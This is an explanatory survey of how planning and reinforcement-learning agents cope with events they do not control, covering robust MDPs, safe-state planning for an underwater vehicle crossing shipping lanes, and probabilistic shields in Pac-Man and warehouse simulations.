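# How Learning Agents Can Be Protected from Events They Do Not Control

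## Events an agent does not control, and three ways to plan for them

A learning agent is a program or robot that learns how to act from data or from trial and error. Most such agents operate around things they do not control, such as pedestrians, ships, other programs and the weather. Since at least the 1990s, researchers in planning, robotics and reinforcement learning (machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards) have studied how an agent should act when one of these things may damage it or spoil its task. Their methods differ in detail, but nearly all assume something about how the uncontrolled part of the world behaves, and many of their failures result from that assumption.

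Such a change is usually called an exogenous event. *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey by Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) that first appeared in 1999, defines exogenous events as those that alter the state of the world much as actions do, but that the decision maker does not control. The definition covers natural processes, such as rain filling a reservoir, and the acts of other agents, such as a driver running a red light. An agent may still be able to predict these events. If it cannot stop a ship from moving, for example, it may predict where the ship will go and keep out of its way.

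### States, actions and rewards

The standard model for these problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and, for every state and action, the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything relevant to predicting the next one. The reward is the number the agent tries to maximize over time, and a policy is its rule for picking an action in each state. A policy's score is the average total reward over all the histories it might produce, weighted by probability.

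Boutilier and colleagues illustrate this with an office robot that fetches mail. Mail arrives in the mailroom with probability 0.2 at every step, wherever the robot is. A designer can include mail arrival in the robot's own actions, so that "move clockwise" takes the robot to the next room and also carries a 20% chance of new mail. Or the designer can describe the move and the arrival separately and then combine them. This is harder than it looks, because if the robot reaches for the mail during the same step in which mail arrives, the result depends on which came first. The effect of two events together can also differ from the effect of either one alone. Lifting either side of a table spills the glass of water on it, but lifting both sides at once does not.

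Where harm comes from outside, the separate description is the more useful one, because it keeps what the agent chose apart from what happened to it. In slightly simplified notation, Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, write the next state as

$$s' = f(s, a, b) + \text{noise}$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the agent's action and *b* is the action of someone or something else. The agent has to choose *a* without controlling *b*, so it needs an assumption about how *b* is chosen. It can treat *b* as random, with odds it knows or can learn. It can assume that *b* will be as harmful as the model allows. Or it can assume that *b* comes from someone who responds to what the agent does.

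### Crossing a lane

For example, a delivery robot may have to cross a lane of traffic. It gains 10 points for crossing and loses 500 for a collision. The risk of a collision is 1% now. If the robot waits one step, it loses 1 point and the risk falls to 0.1%. If it gives up, it scores 0.

- Crossing now is worth 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 5.
- Waiting first is worth 10 − 1 − 0.001 × 500 = 8.5.

An agent that maximises expected reward therefore waits. If the penalty for waiting rises to 5, though, waiting is worth only 4.5, so the same agent crosses now and accepts ten times the risk for a gain of half a point. Its choice changes at a penalty of 4.5. A designer who dislikes that result can raise the collision penalty above 500 or change what counts as a good plan. Boutilier and colleagues describe a common alternative, accepting any plan whose probability of success exceeds some threshold. A robot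 with a 0.5% limit on collision risk waits under either penalty, because crossing now would exceed the limit. On its own, however, the limit gives the robot no reason to prefer a risk of 0.1% to one of 0.4%.

A worst-case agent ignores both percentages and plans for a collision, which is possible at both moments. With the original penalty of 1 for waiting, the two crossings are worth −490 and −491. Giving up is worth 0, so the robot never crosses.

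### Treating the event as random

To treat *b* as random, the agent needs a probability for each thing that might happen in each situation. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, show how much easier these probabilities are to learn when the agent has no influence on them. They split the state into a part the agent controls and a part it does not. For the operator of a dam, tomorrow's water level is today's level plus the inflow minus the release. The operator knows this formula, and only the inflow is uncertain. Their algorithm learns the inflow probabilities by counting how often each inflow level followed each previous level. These counts are valid whatever the operator did with the dam, so each day of data is informative about every policy.

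Regret is the total reward an agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy. For a standard method, the leading term in the guaranteed limit on regret grows with the square root of the product of the number of states and the number of actions. For the method of Maran and colleagues, it grows only with the square root of the number of uncontrolled states. With 100 water levels and 10 possible releases, their term is about 32 times smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors.

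Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, go further and prove that an agent in this position need not explore, meaning that it never has to try an action just to find out what it does. This matters for safety because a robot could learn traffic patterns by watching from the kerb. But the proof requires that the agent already know its reward and how its own actions work. Without that knowledge, they show, an agent that never explores can keep losing reward at a constant rate. The robot could not, for example, learn how its wheels grip wet asphalt by watching cars.

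The other weak point is the premise that *b* does not depend on *a*. A small investor can treat a share price as exogenous, but a very large investor's trades move the price. Maran and colleagues point to a known way of absorbing that effect into the reward. A driver who brakes or speeds up on seeing a robot at the kerb violates the premise more plainly, and counting past traffic from a hidden spot would not reveal that reaction.

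### Planning for the worst

An agent that distrusts its odds can plan against a range of them. In a robust MDP, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out in detail, the agent works with a whole set of plausible transition probabilities and looks for the policy with the best return under the least favourable member of the set:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; R(\pi, P)$$

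Here π is the policy, *P* is one version of the probabilities, 𝒫 is the set of them and *R* is the expected return. The agent needs to know the limits of the set, though not which version is likely, and in practice those limits largely determine what it does. Suppose the robot at the lane knows that the collision risk is at most 2% now and at most 0.2% after one step. In the worst case, crossing now is worth 0 and waiting one step before crossing is worth 8, so the robot sensibly waits and then crosses. The robot that never crossed had no such bounds. It also has an odder defect. When ordered to cross, it goes at once, because its worst-case return is −490 if it crosses now and −491 if it waits. Without bounds, waiting lowers the return by 1 and does not reduce the worst-case collision risk.

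Worst-case planning can therefore lead an agent to take too much risk as well as too little, because it ignores information that would distinguish a bad option from a terrible one. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on the drone's policy, so preparing only for the worst wind may be too conservative, and several policies may tie in the worst case but differ in all others. In one of their models, one action leads to a rewarding state with some unknown probability, and another leads there with twice that probability. If the unknown probability is zero, both actions are worthless, so a worst-case agent has no reason to prefer the second, although it is better in every other case. They propose choosing, from the policies that are best in the worst case, one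 that no other policy can beat in some cases without doing worse in others. This breaks ties with little extra computation. It would not help the robot under orders to cross, because its options differ by a point and so are not tied.

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) addresses a different excess, the assumption that everything goes wrong at once. It lets conditions depart from their normal values in only a limited number of states. A robot crossing five lanes would then prepare for a reckless driver in one or two of them. The difficulty is computation. Grand-Clément shows that for a general set of probabilities, even calculating the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method is fast on all large problems. Researchers usually avoid this by letting the worst case vary independently from state to state, which allows disaster in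 all five lanes. Some of the pessimism of worst-case agents therefore comes from keeping the calculation tractable.

How well the assumption fits also depends on what the other agents want. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, note that it suits Go or poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. It suits driving less well, because other drivers are mostly just trying to get home. Still, a short-sighted version of the idea did well in their tests, which compared 13 planners on grid maps with up to 50 moving agents. Their "safe-agent" discards every move that some neighbour could turn into a collision on the next step, then takes whichever remaining move brings it closest to its goal. It can get stuck forever if another agent parks on its only shortest path, because it waits rather than step aside and lengthen its route. An improved version treats a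 neighbour that has stood still for long enough as an obstacle and goes around it.

### Others who respond

Ganguly and colleagues use the example of an autonomous car merging into a busy lane. A driver may block the car if it pushes in, and others may accelerate and close the gap if it hesitates. The delivery robot could face the same problem. If the next driver speeds up because the robot waits, the risk after one step is still 1%. Waiting is then worth 10 − 1 − 5 = 4, less than the 5 from crossing now, which reverses the earlier advice. Ganguly and colleagues argue that a fixed set of probabilities does not account for this, because the driver's behaviour changes with the agent's policy. They instead plan against an adversary that has its own policy.

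Zhu and Lin show that an agent that knows the other parties' policies exactly can average over their possible actions in each state, include the result in the transition probabilities and solve an ordinary MDP. Since the agent rarely has that knowledge, Zhu and Lin's planners start with a list of candidate policies and revise the probability of each after every move they observe. On the grid maps, each candidate corresponds to a destination, so when a neighbour steps left, the planner raises the probability of destinations on the left. The largest maps required 818 candidates for each neighbour.

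This still assumes that the other agents follow fixed policies and do not learn, which Zhu and Lin call a strong assumption. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the regress that arises without this assumption, in which an agent has to model what another agent will do, then what that agent guesses the first will do, and so on indefinitely.

Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, use a single yes-or-no variable for whether a person is trying to avoid the robot. A "concerned" person trades distance from the robot against progress toward a goal. An "unconcerned" one has not noticed the robot or is unwilling to make way. The robot starts at even odds, updates them as it watches the person walk, and keeps half a metre away from any spot where it puts the probability of a collision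 at 5% or more. In an experiment with a small wheeled robot, an unconcerned person caused 62% more deviation from the robot's shortest path than a concerned one. The experiment used a single set-up with one person and one robot, so the exact figure should not be given much weight. Some increase is to be expected, since the robot has to do all the avoiding when the person does none. A robot that wrongly expects the person to step aside is worse off, because its plan depends on them doing so.

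### Why learning makes it harder

The robot at the lane was given its percentages at the start, but a learning agent has to estimate them from experience, where harmful events are rare. If the true risk is 1% and the robot watches 100 crossings, there is a 37% chance that it sees no collision. A robot that simply counted collisions would then put the risk at zero and value an immediate crossing at 10. It takes about 300 crossings without a collision to rule out a 1% risk with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%.

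Driving data have the same problem on a larger scale. *RCG* (2025), a paper on generating dangerous test scenes, notes that the big datasets overwhelmingly record normal driving. Researchers call this shortage of dangerous events the "curse of rarity". *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that estimates based on crashes alone remain highly sensitive to chance, and that models should also learn from near misses. Collision counts leave out this evidence, such as a car that missed the robot by half a metre.

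As an agent's policy improves, unsafe events disappear from its recent data, and the component that predicts danger trains almost entirely on safe samples. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that this predictor can then forget failures it once recognised. To prevent this, the paper's method stores unsafe experiences separately and draws a fixed share of every training batch from them.

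Outside events also make it harder for an agent to learn from each attempt. In 99 attempts out of 100, a robot that steps out carelessly at 1% risk earns the same reward of 10 as a robot that looked first. Maran and colleagues point out that when luck affects the reward this much, an agent needs many more trials to learn what its own actions contributed.

Some trials also end the learning. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of 72 papers, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) observe that an inexperienced robot can damage or destroy its own equipment. They distinguish the risk of exploring from the risk in the environment itself. A hole in the floor is an exploration risk, because a robot that has mapped the hole can walk around it. A driver who sometimes fails to brake is an environmental risk, because even after the robot learns how often that happens, the same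 crossing will still sometimes end in a collision.

### When no action helps

Some events leave the agent with nothing useful to do afterwards, and a few give it no chance to act beforehand either. For example, a car boxed in at a red light cannot avoid a driver who fails to brake behind it. More often, the agent can protect itself, but only by acting before the event. *Planning with External Events* (Blythe, 2013), first presented in 1994, describes an early planner built to do this.

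The planner's task is to send a package from a post office in Pittsburgh to one in Seattle by taxi and plane. Events have preconditions, just as actions do. A package can get lost only while it is unprotected at an airport, where the probability of loss is 0.1 in each unit of time. The planner first draws up a plan assuming no events will interfere, then looks for events that could break it. It finds that the Seattle taxi may have left the location assumed in the plan (probability 0.477) and that the package may get lost while the taxi is on its way to collect it (0.1).

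Blythe's planner can repair a plan in three ways. It can add a branch for when the event occurs, remove one of the event's preconditions, or rearrange the steps to shorten the time during which the event could occur. For the taxi, the planner adds a branch that skips the drive if the taxi is already at the airport. A branch cannot help with the package, because no action in the model recovers it once it is lost. The planner therefore removes a precondition of the loss, and the final plan stores the package in an airport locker until the taxi arrives.

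Once the package is lost, the agent is in a dead end, a state from which it can no longer reach its goal. Without a locker, the planner could at best have shortened the wait at the airport, making a loss less likely but still possible. Such a planner also cannot guarantee that it will find every threat, because listing all the sequences of events that might defeat a plan is NP-hard. The working system therefore checked only some of them. Later methods focus more on choosing which states the agent enters. Some keep it in safe states, from which no sequence of exogenous events alone can lead to a dead end. Others keep it in viable states, from which some course of action still avoids harm.

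## An underwater vehicle crossing shipping lanes: planning from one safe state to the next

In *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020) developed an agent that stops only in safe states and tested it on a simulated underwater vehicle. The vehicle moves on a grid and has to take samples in certain cells, then return to where it started. Ships cross the same grid along fixed routes, and a ship that moves into the vehicle's cell destroys it.

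The task is a simplified version of real work. Chrpa's lecture slides, *Planning and Acting in Dynamic Environments*, describe a mine hunt in Leixões Harbour, Porto, in which a planning program divided the work among three small vehicles. The program did not account for passing ships, which the simulated task adds.

The agent does not learn, because its designers give it a complete model of what each action does, where each ship can go and what happens in a collision. With this model, they can prove that no ship will ever hit the vehicle, provided the model is right. They could not prove this for an agent that had only watched traffic, because it may not yet have seen the worst thing a ship can do.

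In the model, the vehicle and the ships take turns. The vehicle moves one cell or stays put, and then each ship either moves one cell or stays put. Ten ships can produce up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes after each vehicle move, so a planner that plans for each outcome separately soon runs out of time.

### What counts as safe

In this model, a state is a dead end only if the agent could not reach the goal even with every event in its favor. A destroyed vehicle is in a dead end, and so is an intact one that has permanently lost access to one of its samples.

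A vehicle outside the shipping lanes is in a safe state, because events alone cannot lead it into a dead end. Even if the nearest ship is far away, a vehicle inside a lane is not in a safe state, because the ship could eventually reach the vehicle if the vehicle stayed still.

A robust plan is a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal whichever events occur. Let *I* be the starting state, π the sequence of actions, and δ(*I*, π) the set of all states in which the agent might end up, given every possible combination of events along the way. If *G* is the set of facts that the goal requires, then π is robust when

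$$G \subseteq s \quad \text{for every } s \in \delta(I, \pi)$$

Checking this directly would mean going through all the outcomes again, so Chrpa and colleagues use a planner that keeps two lists as it steps through a plan, one of facts that events might have made true and one of facts they might have made false. It assumes that an event can occur if its conditions might hold, but allows an action only if its conditions certainly hold. For example, a ship two cells from a crossing could enter it on the ship's second turn, so the vehicle must leave that cell no later than its own second move.

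The shortcut rules out every plan that could fail, but it also rules out some that would have worked. It gets more restrictive with every step, because the ships could be in more places. Long robust plans are therefore rare, and the agent usually has to complete its mission in several short ones.

### The algorithm

Chrpa and colleagues call an action unsafe if it may leave the agent in an unsafe state, as entering a lane does. Their agent works as follows:

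1. It looks for a robust plan for the whole mission. If it finds one, it carries it out.
2. Otherwise, it looks for an ordinary plan with no more than one unsafe action in a row. If there is none, it allows two in a row, then three, up to a set maximum.
3. It finds the longest opening stretch of this plan that will work whatever the ships do and that ends in a safe state. It carries out that stretch, checks where the ships are and repeats the step with the rest of the plan.
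4. If there is no such stretch, it looks for a robust detour to the next safe state on its route. If there is no detour either, it waits for one turn and checks again.

If the vehicle starts in a safe state, it will be in a safe state every time it stops to check. It crosses lanes between stops only when the planner has established that no ship can reach it during the crossing.

In Chrpa and colleagues' example, the vehicle starts in the bottom right corner and its route crosses a ship's path twice. At the first crossing, the vehicle needs 5 steps to get across and the ship needs 8 to get in its way, so the vehicle goes ahead without checking again. The ship does have time to reach the second crossing, so the vehicle stops before that crossing, sees where the ship is and finds a robust detour behind it. The detour works because this ship can only move forwards.

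### Ships and shrinking platforms

The second test environment, Perestroika, is named after a video game. The agent walks across a grid of platforms and collects items. Some platforms are solid. The others can shrink from large to medium to small and then vanish, killing the agent if it is standing on one. A vanished platform can later reappear at full size.

Chrpa and colleagues designed six problems in each environment and ran four methods 100 times on each problem. Two of the methods ignore events when planning. One of these makes a new plan when its next action is blocked, and the other does so after every event. The third method calculates the minimum number of steps in which events could destroy the agent, and heads for the nearest safe state if its next action would bring that number below two. The fourth is the safe-state method. The table shows the number of successful runs for half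 of the problems, with the average number of actions in those runs in brackets. AUV stands for autonomous underwater vehicle.

| Problem | Replan when blocked | Replan after every event | Retreat when danger is near | Safe-state method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUV-1 (one ship) | 76 (37.3) | 88 (36.7) | 100 (41.8) | 100 (38.6) |
| AUV-2 (two ships) | 49 (39.2) | 57 (35.9) | 98 (45.8) | 100 (32.9) |
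| AUV-3 (three ships) | 50 (37.6) | 47 (39.7) | 80 (45.1) | 100 (40.4) |
| Perestroika-1 | 24 (21.6) | 15 (24.1) | 100 (60.8) | 100 (28.8) |
| Perestroika-4 | 1 (40.0) | 0 (none) | 100 (118.5) | 100 (56.5) |
| Perestroika-5 | 3 (42.7) | 1 (46.0) | 83 (153.1) | 100 (58.0) |

The safe-state method succeeded in every run on all 12 problems. The agent's survival was expected because the simulator followed the same rules as the agent's model. The proof does not guarantee that the agent will finish, but it did so in every run.

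On 10 of the 12 problems, replanning after every event succeeded less often than replanning only when blocked. Each new plan ignores future events just as the old one did, so the agent may still run into the next ship. Replanning after every event also took far longer, averaging 44 seconds of planning on AUV-6, compared with less than a second for replanning when blocked and 7 seconds for the safe-state method.

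The number of extra actions needed for safety looks small in the shipping problems and larger in Perestroika. On Perestroika-4, the safe-state method averaged 56.5 actions and replanning when blocked averaged 40. But the averages count only successful runs, and replanning when blocked succeeded in just one run out of 100. This makes it look faster than it is. An agent that does not wait is more likely to die in runs that require a long wait, so its average favors runs in which the platforms happen to stay large, which are both quick and survivable. On Perestroika-1, the safe-state method took about 7 more actions, but replanning when blocked failed about three times for every success.

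Too much caution was also inefficient. The method that retreats from danger needed about twice as many actions as the safe-state method on Perestroika-1 and Perestroika-4, and seven times as many on Perestroika-6, because its threshold makes the agent turn back from any platform that isn't large. A large platform may shrink to medium after the agent steps onto it and could then vanish in two more steps, which is just within the limit. The safe-state method would cross a medium platform if the agent could get off in time.

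Chrpa and colleagues also tried a planner that prepares a response to every possible outcome. It solved AUV-1 in 987 seconds but solved none of the other problems within half an hour. The safe-state method spent an average of 0.4 seconds planning on AUV-1.

### Where the method gets stuck

Experts have to give the agent its model, including which states are safe. If they wrongly mark a cell as free of ships, the safety guarantee does not hold there.

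The agent may also never finish. If no robust stretch or detour becomes available, it waits in its safe state forever, an extreme case of what roboticists call freezing. Chrpa and colleagues see a practical benefit in this, since a stuck vehicle is at least intact, but an operator who needs the samples may disagree.

Three shrinking platforms in a row show how this can happen. A large platform can vanish in three turns. The agent reaches the third platform three turns after it last stood on solid ground, so that platform could vanish under it even if it was large at the start. No fixed sequence of actions is robust, but a plan that responds to events works. The agent steps onto the first platform if it is medium or large, then checks the other two. If the second is at least medium and the third is large, it crosses. Otherwise it waits, and if its own platform becomes small, it steps back.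 The safe-state method cannot find this plan because it only commits to fixed sequences between safe states. The replanning methods sometimes get across by luck.

### Choosing crossings that will open

In a 2021 follow-up, *On Eventual Applicability of Plans in Dynamic Environments with Cyclic Phenomena*, Chrpa, Pilát and Med address the first two of these problems. They identify safe states from the model by checking which events can be reversed by later ones. A ship that moves along its lane can come back and a platform that vanishes can reappear, but a destroyed vehicle cannot be restored. The agent is in a safe state if the goal is still reachable and only reversible events can happen while it waits.

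The planner then checks each crossing before including it in a plan. Suppose a ship wanders up and down the middle column of a small grid, and the vehicle has to get from the left side to the right. If the vehicle crosses in the middle row, the ship is never more than one cell from the crossing point, so the vehicle can never enter safely. If it crosses in the bottom row, it can wait in the corner until the ship reaches the top, which gives it time to cross. Both routes contain one unsafe action, so the 2020 rule of limiting consecutive unsafe actions does not distinguish between them, whereas the newer planner accepts only the bottom row.

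The vehicle will eventually finish such a plan if events are "fair", meaning that every event that can happen has a chance of happening. This holds for a ship that wanders at random, but not for one whose captain is trying to block the vehicle.

Chrpa and colleagues compared the two planners on 16 problems, all designed to have a solution of the new type. The new planner solved all of them. The 2020 planner solved 5, got stuck in 8 and found no plan within ten minutes in the other 3. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older method, because the agent waited when its plan was blocked instead of looking for a detour, which it would have done in 2020.

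Waiting can take up most of the mission. In one problem, three ships used adjacent lanes and the vehicle had to cross all the lanes in one go. Its plan had 29 actions but took an average of 136 steps to carry out, because the vehicle spent 107 of them waiting for a gap. The newer planner's routes can also be slower than the older planner's. On a 10-by-10 grid with six wandering ships, the newer planner's plan took 154 steps, compared with 116 for the older one's. However, the newer planner found its plan in less than a second, while the older one needed almost four minutes.

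### If ships can move any distance

Both methods assume that a ship moves at most one cell for each action of the vehicle. The 5-against-8 crossing depends on this, because it becomes deadly if the ship can cover eight cells while the vehicle covers one. Merchant ships are usually faster than small underwater vehicles, so a designer would have to choose the cell size and the length of a turn carefully.

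Chrpa and Karpas dropped the assumption in their 2024 paper, *On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events*. In their model, any finite sequence of events can occur between two actions, because actions and events may take different amounts of time and the model does not specify how long. A vehicle following a robust plan therefore cannot cross a ship's lane on the surface. In an extended version of the task, it can cross by diving where the water is deep. Although this requirement is strict, it lets the vehicle carry out a robust plan without tracking the ships, and a human supervisor can read the plan as a simple list of steps.

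Chrpa and Karpas check whether a plan is robust by using an ordinary planning program to search for a sequence of events that would make the plan fail, by blocking one of its actions or spoiling the goal. If no such sequence exists, the plan is robust.

They prove that this check is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. In the worst case, every known method takes exponential time. To prove that the check is this hard, they take any ordinary planning problem, turn all its actions into events, and add another event that raises a flag once the original goal holds. They then give the agent an empty plan and the goal of keeping the flag down. The empty plan is robust exactly when the original problem has no solution. Checking robust plans is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether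 an ordinary planning problem is unsolvable, which was already known to be PSPACE-complete.

Finding a robust plan may be harder still. Chrpa and Karpas show that a program can always determine whether a robust plan exists, but their upper limit on the length of the shortest one is doubly exponential in the size of the problem. They believe the resulting estimate of difficulty can be tightened and plan to return to it.

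The check used in practice is faster. It records everything that events could have brought about and never removes anything, so it can reject good plans. For example, if a ship has fuel for only two moves, the check still treats the tank as full after each move, and so counts the ship as able to reach any cell in its lane.

Chrpa and Karpas tested whether an ordinary planner that ignores events would still produce robust plans. In the original shipping task, it produced them for 5 of 6 problems, mainly because there was a vehicle on each side of the lanes and so little need to cross. In the version with deep water, it produced one for only 1 of 6, since diving serves no purpose if ships are ignored. Their own generator found a robust plan for every problem. In the deep-water problems, these plans were at most 4 actions longer than the ordinary ones that had failed the check. The slowest search,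 for a 30-action plan, took 14 minutes.

A vehicle that cannot dive may still be able to wait for a ship to leave. *On Verifying Linear Execution Strategies in Planning Against Nature* (Chrpa and Karpas, 2024) attaches a condition to each action in a fixed sequence, such as "enter the lane once the ship has passed". This works if each ship passes through only once. If ships go back and forth in their lanes and never leave, no such plan exists, because a ship could always return while the vehicle is crossing. The order of actions also has to be fixed in advance, so no single sequence works if a ship drops an object at a random place and the vehicle has to fetch it.

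*On Generating Robust Plans and Linear Execution Strategies in Planning Against Nature* (Chrpa and Karpas, 2025) moved from checking plans with waiting conditions to generating them. *Complete and Optimal Robust Planning Against Nature* (Chrpa and Karpas, 2026) presented the first two algorithms that find a robust plan whenever one exists. With a suitable search method, the plan is also optimal. The faster algorithm quickly estimates what events can certainly change and what they might change, and runs the slow sabotage check only where the two estimates differ.

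They tested it on 12 problems involving ships with limited fuel or dogs tied to leashes of fixed length, which the agent has to pass without being bitten. The older generator reported that none of the problems had a solution, but nine did, and the new algorithms solved all nine. The faster new algorithm took up to about three minutes, while the older generator gave its wrong answers in under a second.

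### Testing a policy that an agent has learned

A designer can also use this type of model to check an agent that has learned its policy. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) builds on a procedure that takes a learned policy, finds a path that ends in failure, and looks for the decision that made the failure possible. The designer can then repair the policy at that decision.

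The procedure needs to know from which states the agent could still have avoided failure. Schmalz and Jain call these states safe, but they correspond to what the previous section called viable states. A vehicle in the middle of a lane with a ship three cells away is in a viable state, because it can still leave. It is not in a safe state as Chrpa and colleagues define it, because the ship would hit it if it stayed. To find the viable states, one can give every failure state the value 1 and every other state the value 0, and then update the values repeatedly:

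$$V(s) \leftarrow \min_{a} \; \max_{s'} \; V(s')$$

Here *s'* ranges over the states that might follow action *a*. The agent picks the action with the best worst case. When the values stop changing, the states with value 0 are the viable ones. A policy is at fault if, in a viable state, it takes an action that may lead to a state with value 1.

Speed is again the difficulty. Working backwards from all failures takes time proportional to the size of the model, but most models contain too many failures for this to be practical. An earlier algorithm searches forwards from the state in question and is usually fast. Schmalz and Jain constructed a case in which it has to follow every path separately, which means more than a million paths in a model with just 42 states. Their algorithm starts from an existing policy, tries to prove that the policy is safe, and changes it only where the proof fails.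 It was about as fast as the earlier one on the standard tests and exponentially faster on a version of the game Flappy Bird.

A designer could run the same kind of check before each action to block bad choices while the agent is still learning. Either way, someone has to list everything that might follow each action, and the checks will miss a ship that leaves its lane if the list doesn't include that possibility.

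## Pac-Man among ghosts: blocking risky actions while an agent learns

A shield is a component that blocks risky actions before the agent can take them. The strictest kind blocks every action that could lead to harm, however unlikely the harm is. In the arcade game Pac-Man, such a shield would often block every move. Pac-Man runs through a maze eating dots and loses if a ghost catches it. The ghosts move partly at random and can reach every corridor, so no part of the maze is safe, unlike the water outside the shipping lanes.

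In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2020, first circulated in 2018), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues designed a shield that allows small risks. An agent can use the shield from the start of training, when it tries many moves at random.

### How the shield works

Calculating the risk of a move requires a model of the ghosts. Jansen and colleagues watch each ghost in small mazes and count its moves. To reduce the number of observations they need, they record only Pac-Man's rough position relative to the ghost, such as near or far, north or south. If a ghost at a junction turned left 30 times out of 40 when Pac-Man was nearby to the west, that turn has a probability of 0.75 in the model.

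They then build the shield's model of the game, an MDP that records the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and whose turn it is. The model leaves out the dots because they affect only the score, and tracking each one would double the number of states. For the classic maze, this reduces the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹².

For each possible move, a program calculates the probability that a ghost will catch Pac-Man within the next ten steps if Pac-Man plays as safely as possible afterwards. The horizon has to be short because, however well Pac-Man plays, a ghost will often catch it eventually, so without a time limit every move would look equally bad. Errors in the ghost model also build up over longer periods.

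Even 10¹² states are too many to handle at once. The program therefore treats each situation and each ghost separately, skips ghosts that are too far away to matter, and combines the results. The largest maze still took about five and a half hours on one processor core.

If *r*(*a*) is the calculated risk of move *a*, the shield allows the move when

$$\delta \cdot r(a) \le \min_{a'} r(a')$$

The right-hand side is the risk of the safest available move, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Suppose the safest move has a risk of 0.02 and another has 0.05. At δ = 0.5, the left-hand side for the riskier move is 0.025, so the shield blocks it. At δ = 0.3, it is 0.015, so the shield allows the move. At δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest moves, and at δ = 0, it blocks nothing.

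Because the limit is relative, the shield never blocks the safest move, so Pac-Man always has a move to make. Oddly, the shield is also most lenient when Pac-Man is in the most danger. If the safest move has a risk of 0.4, a shield with δ = 0.5 allows a move with a risk of 0.8. If the safest move has no risk, the shield blocks every move that has any, even one in a million, whenever δ is above zero.

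### Results against one to four ghosts

Pac-Man trained for 300 games on each board, with and without the shield. It gained 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the board, and lost 1 point for each step and 500 for being caught. The table shows results from the training games.

| Board and ghosts | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average score without shield | Average score with shield |
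|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

The learner was a weak player that chose its moves based on three facts: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. A better player would probably have won more often without a shield, so the jump from 4% to 84% mainly shows how much a shield can help a weak player. On the largest board, the shield raised the average score by almost 470 points, but Pac-Man never won.

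Jansen and colleagues attribute the poor results against three and four ghosts to the ten-step horizon. Suppose two ghosts are approaching Pac-Man from opposite ends of a long corridor, both more than ten steps away. Every move has a calculated risk of zero, so the shield lets Pac-Man go further into the corridor. Once the ghosts are within ten steps, every move may be dangerous, and the shield can only allow the least dangerous one.

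Treating the ghosts separately probably makes this worse. With one ghost on the left and another on the right, each looks avoidable on its own because Pac-Man can run the other way, but he can't run in both directions at once.

A longer horizon can prevent this kind of mistake, but it can also greatly reduce the agent's reward. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues tested horizons from 6 to 200 steps in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In one task, the agent chose between two roads, each 100 steps long, and the more rewarding road was more dangerous. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the agent took the dangerous road, and about 40% of its trips were unsafe. With horizons of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and no trips were unsafe, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In another task, the agent visited checkpoints near a gravity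 well. Lengthening the horizon from 6 to 200 steps cut the share of unsafe episodes from 47% to 1.5%, and the reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

A shield can also look further ahead by checking whole manoeuvres. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a component to estimate the probability that a manoeuvre of several steps will finish safely. It learns from one-step risk estimates and does not need a complete model of the environment. In simulated navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with a shield that checked single steps, and the agent performed its task equally well.

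### When the shield gets in the way

Jansen and colleagues also tested their shield on a forklift truck in a simulated warehouse. The truck fetches packages and takes them to an exit while other trucks do the same, and some corridors may be too narrow for two trucks to pass. The most dangerous area is around the exit, because every truck has to go there.

The truck succeeded in 16% of its training runs without a shield, 31% with a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit, and 71% with a shield at the nearest eight. Shielding more crossings made little further difference. A designer who knows where vehicles are likely to meet can therefore skip much of the computation.

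A shield can also stop an agent from finishing its task, for example by repeatedly blocking the only route to the last dot. When the agent stops making progress, Jansen and colleagues lower δ slightly, then restore it once progress resumes. This takes no new computation, because the shield has already stored the risks and only the threshold changes.

However, lowering δ does not help if Pac-Man has a move with no risk. Any positive risk multiplied by a positive δ is still more than zero, so the shield keeps blocking the route to the dot, and Pac-Man may circle safely forever. Only δ = 0 would open the route, but that switches the shield off.

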